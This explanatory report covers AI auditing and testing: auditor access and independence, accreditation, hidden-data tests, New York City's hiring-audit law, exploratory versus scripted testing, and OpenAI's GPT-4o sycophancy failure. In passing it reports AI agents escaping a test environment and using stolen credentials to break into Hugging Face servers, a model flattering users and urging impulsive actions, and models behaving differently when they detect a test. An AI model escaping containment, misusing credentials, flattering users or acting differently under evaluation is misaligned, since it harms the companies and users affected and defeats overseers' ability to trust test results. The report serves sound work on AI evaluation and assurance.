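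In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

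The researchers give a different account. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

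The letter explains the other two cases differently. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove it when it was no longer needed. The department did not, and Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs.

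The main disagreement is over whether the policies were clear. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which policy each person broke or what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator. But if the rules were changing during the investigation, employees could not have known what they were allowed to say.

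In either case, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with auditors. Korbak and colleagues fear this, and ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors now include one on discussions with employees. Before its own audit, the lender could similarly list the people the auditor may interview, the few subjects that need approval, and who will give that approval within a day. It should also promise in writing that nobody will suffer for an honest answer.

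### Who certifies the auditors

The lender also has to judge whether the auditor is competent. Fathom reports that Brown feels sorry for clients in this position, because they cannot tell from outside which firms can do the work. Large companies tend to rely on reputation and personal contacts.

Older industries use accreditation, in which a recognised body checks the organisations that test or certify others. Several international standards set out what it looks for:

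- ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI.

Accreditation covers only the kinds of work the accrediting body has examined. A laboratory accredited to test software security might know nothing about loans. Accreditation shows that a laboratory can carry out a test properly, but not that the client has asked for the right test.

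*Going pro* (2025), from the UK's Ada Lovelace Institute, examines the case for making AI assurance a profession. It describes assurance, meaning independent checks and their results, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. DSIT, the British government's technology department, takes a similar view. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the assurance market's main problems.

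Three measures in American states approach the problem in different ways, according to the Transparency Coalition.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to bring interested groups together to set standards and procedures for independent verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or carry out an AI audit |
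| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend legislation |

California has gone further than Virginia, which may consider a licensing bill in early 2027. A register lets clients check whether an auditor is listed and could let the state remove bad auditors. But if applicants only have to fill in a form, a place on the register may reassure clients without showing that the auditor knows how to test. SB 813's standards could provide that evidence.

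Strict entry rules could also exclude good auditors while the methods are still changing. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialities. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, similar to the one that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This structure seems sensible, because the lender's auditor needs to understand credit decisions more than biological weapons.

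It is also unclear how far an auditor would be liable if the lender's assistant passed an audit and then unlawfully refused thousands of applicants. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages firms from entering the market and makes insurers reluctant to cover them. But auditors who faced no liability would have less reason to be careful.

### Standing tests on hidden data

An audit usually ends with a report about one product. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *AI Evaluation Authorities*, show how to turn an audit into a test that can be run on other products. They started with an audit of the language model RoBERTa and some of its variants, which people had downloaded about 27 million times in one month. Each of the team's earlier audits had taken several months and covered a single system, so auditors working by hand could not keep up.

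The audit concerned software that recognises names of people, places and other things in text. The researchers kept one part of it, a test of whether a system recognises people's names equally well when the names are common in different languages. They rebuilt this as a permanent service that works in four steps:

1. A developer submits a system.
2. The service runs it on a set of names that the developer can't see.
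3. The service adds up the results for each language.
4. The developer receives a dated report with the totals but none of the names.

The secrecy means a developer may learn that the system does badly on Somali names without learning which ones. Chadda and colleagues accept this because they want developers to look for the underlying fault instead of correcting individual answers. They also set no pass mark, because the right standard depends on how someone will use the system.

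The study demonstrated the service on three name-recognition models, which shows that it can run but not that it makes products safer. The study suggests that the service could help prevent failures like one at Facebook, whose software failed to flag propaganda in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili for the terrorist group al-Shabaab. But the researchers had no access to Facebook's system, so they were guessing that name recognition caused that failure.

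Hidden data can also lose its value if a developer can take the test repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test with 200 hidden items. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or roughly 94%. Real versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but hidden tests still need a limit on attempts, as release tests do.

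NIST announced its AITE programme, a larger scheme of this kind, on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS, the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, using models that work with both images and text. Researchers can contribute data for NIST to test leading models on, and developers can submit a model to compare it with others. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, starting with a small number of outside models.

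NIST warns that early results cover too few tasks to predict performance in general, and that publishing a result does not mean the government approves of the product. The programme doesn't yet test loan decisions, but a financial regulator could copy the method with a hidden set of fictional applications. Since the lender can't hand over its rented model, the regulator would have to send the applications to the assistant, and would need the supplier to agree to keep them secret.

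### What happened under New York City's audit law

New York City has tried compulsory audits on a large scale. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

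The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still meet the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

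For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice for candidates, fewer than 5% in each case.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool didn't assist decisions enough for the law to cover it. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right. Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it.

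The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's complaint line also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as an example of an audit rule too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public.

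The scope seems to be the main fault, because better auditors could not have checked tools that employers never submitted. The city was like an auditor who samples from a list of approved releases. It could have required every large employer to declare its hiring software, including tools it considered exempt, and then checked a random sample of the exemptions.

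## What formal and ad hoc testing each find and miss

An auditor can confirm that the lender follows its testing procedure without learning whether the procedure finds more faults than a few underwriters would by trying the assistant for an afternoon. Several experiments have compared structured with unstructured testing, mostly on older language software or ordinary programs. All of this testing was informal under the Australian standard's definition, because no release depended on the results. The experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of listing what to test from the effect of writing test cases in advance, which formal testing usually combines. The lender's figures below are invented.

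### A list of what to test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test. One uses simple cases with known answers. The other two are metamorphic tests, which change the input and check that the output either stays the same or moves in a known direction.

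The researchers gave 18 people two hours to test a model that predicted whether two questions meant the same thing. Six people had no guidance, six had a short list of capabilities, and six had the list and a tool that generated many test cases from a template.

| Average per person | No guidance | List only | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
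| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full method wrote more than twice as many tests as the unguided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain came with the list alone, which is the easiest part to copy. The groups were small, and the participants judged for themselves which bugs mattered, although the results were nearly identical when a new person rated the bugs.

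Only one participant had worked on this task before, and experts might need a list less. But CheckList also helped the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment model, which classifies text as positive or negative. The team already had its own benchmarks and added examples after fixing bugs. In a five-hour CheckList session, it devised about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. There was no comparison group, so five more hours of the team's usual testing might also have found some of them.

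Later experiments on language models have had mixed results. According to the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a 2022 tool called AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs. A language model proposed the tests and people guided it, so the tool combined exploration with structure.

*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports less benefit from structure when AI models review software. A long written protocol did no better than a one-sentence prompt. When the researchers repeated the test on older models, the protocol scored 3.1 points lower, with an interval from −15.6 to +10.4, so a moderate benefit remains possible. A larger model raised the score by 13.5 points. A checklist may help people mainly by reminding them of things they would otherwise forget, and a capable model may need fewer reminders.

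### Test cases written in advance

Exploratory testers decide what to try next after seeing the last result, while scripted testers write the steps and expected results beforehand. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) compared the two approaches on jEdit, a text editor to which the researchers had added defects. It repeated a 2007 experiment by Itkonen and colleagues without the time limit. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used the same editor and included professional testers.

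| | 2007 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students, using both methods | 51 students, using both methods | 46 students and 24 professionals, each using one method |
| Time allowed | 90 minutes per method, after about 7 hours of writing scripts | No limit | 90 minutes, including writing scripts |
| Average defects found by exploring | 7.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| Average defects found with scripts | 6.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
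| Statistically significant difference | No | No | Yes |

Scripts did not help people find significantly more defects in any of the experiments. The large difference in 2014 is partly due to the time limit, because the scripted testers had to spend some of their 90 minutes writing scripts. But the exploratory testers also found harder and more serious defects. They found 30 defects that needed a combination of three or more inputs to trigger, while the scripted testers found two. Severe or critical defects made up 45% of what the exploratory testers found, compared with 26% for the scripted testers.

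None of the experiments measured the value of using a script again. In 2013 the students spent an average of 14.1 hours writing scripts and 5.4 hours running them, compared with 4.6 hours exploring. If people always ran the scripts by hand, reusing them would never save time. If a computer could run them at almost no cost, they would take less time than exploring from the fourth round onwards:

3 × 4.6 = 13.8 hours, and 4 × 4.6 = 18.4 hours

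The lender runs its suite every month and after most changes, so it would soon recover the time. However, four rounds of exploratory testing could each find new faults, while the scripts would keep checking for the same ones.

The 2013 results also suggest that adding another explorer is better than giving one person more time. Students who spent longer on scripted testing tended to find more defects, but time spent exploring had almost no relationship with the number found. Each student found only five or six defects in the features they had to explore, but together they found 40 of the 48 known defects by exploring.

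These findings apply only partly to AI. A text editor usually does the same thing every time, so one failure establishes a defect. Suppose the lender's assistant misreads income in 2% of files. An underwriter who tries 30 files has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes, and one who sees a single mistake can't tell whether the rate is 2% or 10%. Exploring is a good way to discover a type of fault, but the lender needs a larger, fixed set of items to measure how often it occurs.

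### OpenAI's sycophancy failure

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's formal and informal tests gave conflicting results.

Before the release, OpenAI ran fixed evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions of a product. Experienced staff also had long conversations with the new model, and OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks". The fixed evaluations generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of these expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

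The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure.

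None of the evaluations in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but were harmful together. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up ratings, so the one for this release was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

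OpenAI then committed to several changes:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.
- Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative.
- Someone would have to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.

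These changes also allowed a tester's informal judgement to stop a release. The developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake behind the failure was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, is more sympathetic to OpenAI's decision. It estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release, and points out that odd models are common and their faults are hard to identify. This explains why a vague warning was easy to dismiss. But the number of good scores should have carried little weight, because a hundred tests that don't measure flattery provide almost no evidence about it.

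The case does not prove that expert impressions are more reliable than formal tests. The testers didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. Suppose 5% of a company's updates are harmful, and its testers feel uneasy about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the others. The chance that an update is harmful, given that the testers are uneasy, is

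(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%

That is more than three times the usual risk, but most of the worrying updates would still be harmless. A company that blocked them all would lose many good releases, but if it ignored the testers, it would miss its best warning. It would do better to delay the release briefly and test for possible causes of the testers' unease.

### How formal programmes go wrong

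Teams can start to optimise for the test. Using thumbs-up ratings in both training and testing makes this likely, because a model can earn better ratings without giving better answers. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues more broadly that choosing updates by A/B test will favour models that keep people using the product. The argument is plausible, but the post does not measure how far this has happened. The lender could make the same mistake by rewarding its developers when underwriters overrule the assistant less often. The developers might then make its recommendations more persuasive instead of more accurate.

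Teams also measure what is easy to score. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on a benchmark's sentences containing negation but failed 85% of simple sentences in which a negation at the end reversed the meaning, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The benchmark average was easy to calculate but did not reveal this weakness. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their work and style.

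Old tests can lose their value even if nobody has leaked the answers. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Evaluations written for the earlier uses could still run without errors while covering a shrinking share of what people did. The lender would face the same problem if its applicants changed from mostly salaried workers to mostly freelancers.

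Treating a pass as proof of safety is dangerous. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial sentiment models they tested passed simple fairness checks, such as classifying "I am a black woman" as neutral, but concluded only that the models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Anthropic's evaluations missed the infrastructure faults of 2025. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes a good result harder to trust.

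### Objections to the authority of evaluations

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments treat evaluations as if they were technical standards. A standard has authority because experts, and often the groups it affects, have agreed on it. Other industries use evaluations to check products against an agreed standard, but in AI, evaluations have come first and often take the standard's place.

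New benchmarks appear constantly and nobody has agreed which ones matter, so AI companies can choose those that suit them. By publishing evaluations of child safety or election misinformation, they can also present themselves as experts on those subjects, which makes political and moral choices about acceptable harm look like technical ones.

Abdu and Jacobs cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who told the US Senate that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding. They interpret his testimony as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving the industry's experts in charge. But Amodei was right that the methods were immature, and he has since called for mandatory outside testing, so the same premise can also support stricter rules.

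Standards have similar weaknesses, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge. Companies have used them for marketing and have influenced the committees that write them. Since around the 1980s, small groups of firms have also written standards without consulting widely. Wide consultation can be slow, and Europe's standards organisations missed two deadlines for the AI Act. It seems reasonable to use evaluations before standards exist, as long as whoever publishes a result explains who chose the test and the pass mark. For example, the lender should not call its 95% threshold for income an industry standard, because its own head of lending chose it.

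In a joint comment on NIST's draft guidance, NFHA and other civil rights groups support the draft overall but argue that the most consequential decision is what to measure. A team can run an evaluation perfectly and still miss discrimination if nobody included it in the objectives. The groups want legal and compliance staff to help set those objectives, and discriminatory outputs to count as a worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies. They also ask for results for each protected group, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when an evaluation reveals harm.

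The draft's limited scope is a partial answer, since voluntary guidance can't require anything and can reasonably leave monitoring to other documents. It is a weaker answer on discrimination, because anyone who designs a benchmark has to decide what it measures. The request for advice on what to do next is also sensible, since the interviews with practitioners found that teams often collect results without knowing how to act on them.

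### What formal testing costs

Most published cost estimates cover compliance with the whole EU AI Act, including documentation and human oversight, so they overstate the cost of testing alone. According to DataGuidance, an early study for the European Commission estimated an average cost of about €30,000 a year for each AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, cites Commission analysis that puts the cost much higher for a smaller company with a high-risk system, at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

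Estimates differ partly because of a dispute over whether to count the quality management system, which ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included it and said it would cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". Both could be right about different companies, since a bank already has much of what it needs, whereas a start-up may have to build everything.

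The lender receives 10,000 applications a year, so compliance at €30,000 a year would cost €3 per application. At DIGITALEUROPE's upper figures, the first three years would cost €619,000, or about €21 per application, if the yearly charge began in the second year. The association published these figures while campaigning for lighter rules, and they are maximums, so the lender should not treat them as typical.

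BSI (2025) charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system under the Act, so a ten-day assessment would cost €23,900. The lender would not have to pay this, because it can assess itself.

Its own staff would spend most of their time on the test items. Writing and checking 600 items at 20 minutes each would take 200 hours. These estimates leave out benefits such as fewer wrongful refusals, so they can't show whether the work is worth the money.

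### Using exploration and the suite together

Different methods tend to find different faults. Afzal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on software specifications in which only 44% of the defects were found by more than one technique. They also cite a review that found that combining testers revealed more defects than combining techniques. The lender should therefore ask several people to explore the assistant, and turn what they find into tests.

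Session-based testing, which Jonathan Bach described in 2000, gives exploratory testing a structure. Each tester works for a limited time on a short written mission, then reports to a test lead. The lender could hold two 90-minute sessions before each release. The mission might be to look for poor treatment of people with seasonal incomes, using a list of capabilities to suggest what to try. Each tester would save every input, output and version number.

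Suppose two underwriters work separately. One finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, including six that both found. If they were equally likely to notice any fault, the total number would be about

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

They have found 16 different faults, so about four probably remain. The real number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to notice. If they had found no faults in common, the lender would have good reason to hold another session.

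In one of the faults, the assistant treats the winter gap in a fruit picker's earnings as a lost job and recommends refusal. The test engineer runs the same file 20 times and gets the wrong recommendation in seven, so the fault recurs. The suite owner then writes 20 variations, with different seasonal jobs and lengths of gap, and hides six of them from the developers. After the developers repair the prompt, the suite runs all 20 on every new version, so the underwriters can spend their next session on something else.

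Scoring criteria often change during this work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people used a tool that helped them write criteria for judging a model's answers. The researchers describe "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade answers, but grading changes what they think the criteria should be. Three of the nine revised theirs after seeing the results. This makes it difficult for any programme to fix its criteria in advance. The lender can let underwriters revise the criteria freely during exploration, then fix them before the release test. If someone changes their mind during that test, the new criterion should go into the next version of the suite.

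The lender also needs a rule for cases where the suite and the explorers disagree.

| | Explorers find nothing serious | Explorers are uneasy |
|---|---|---|
| Suite passes | Release | Hold the release for two days and write tests for the suspected fault |
| Suite fails | Check the items and the grader, then repair the assistant | Repair the assistant, then repeat both kinds of testing |

If nobody can write a test for the unease within two days, the head of lending decides whether to release and records the reasons. A short delay like this would have given OpenAI's staff time to try some prompts that invite flattery.

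The lender can check how well the two methods work by copying the jEdit experiments. An engineer plants ten faults, such as an out-of-date policy and a credit-record tool that returns the wrong person's file, in a separate copy of the assistant. Explorers who don't know about the faults then test the copy, and the engineer runs the suite on it. Suppose the suite catches six faults and the explorers catch five, three of them also caught by the suite. Together they have found eight, and the lender should write its next tests for the two that both missed.
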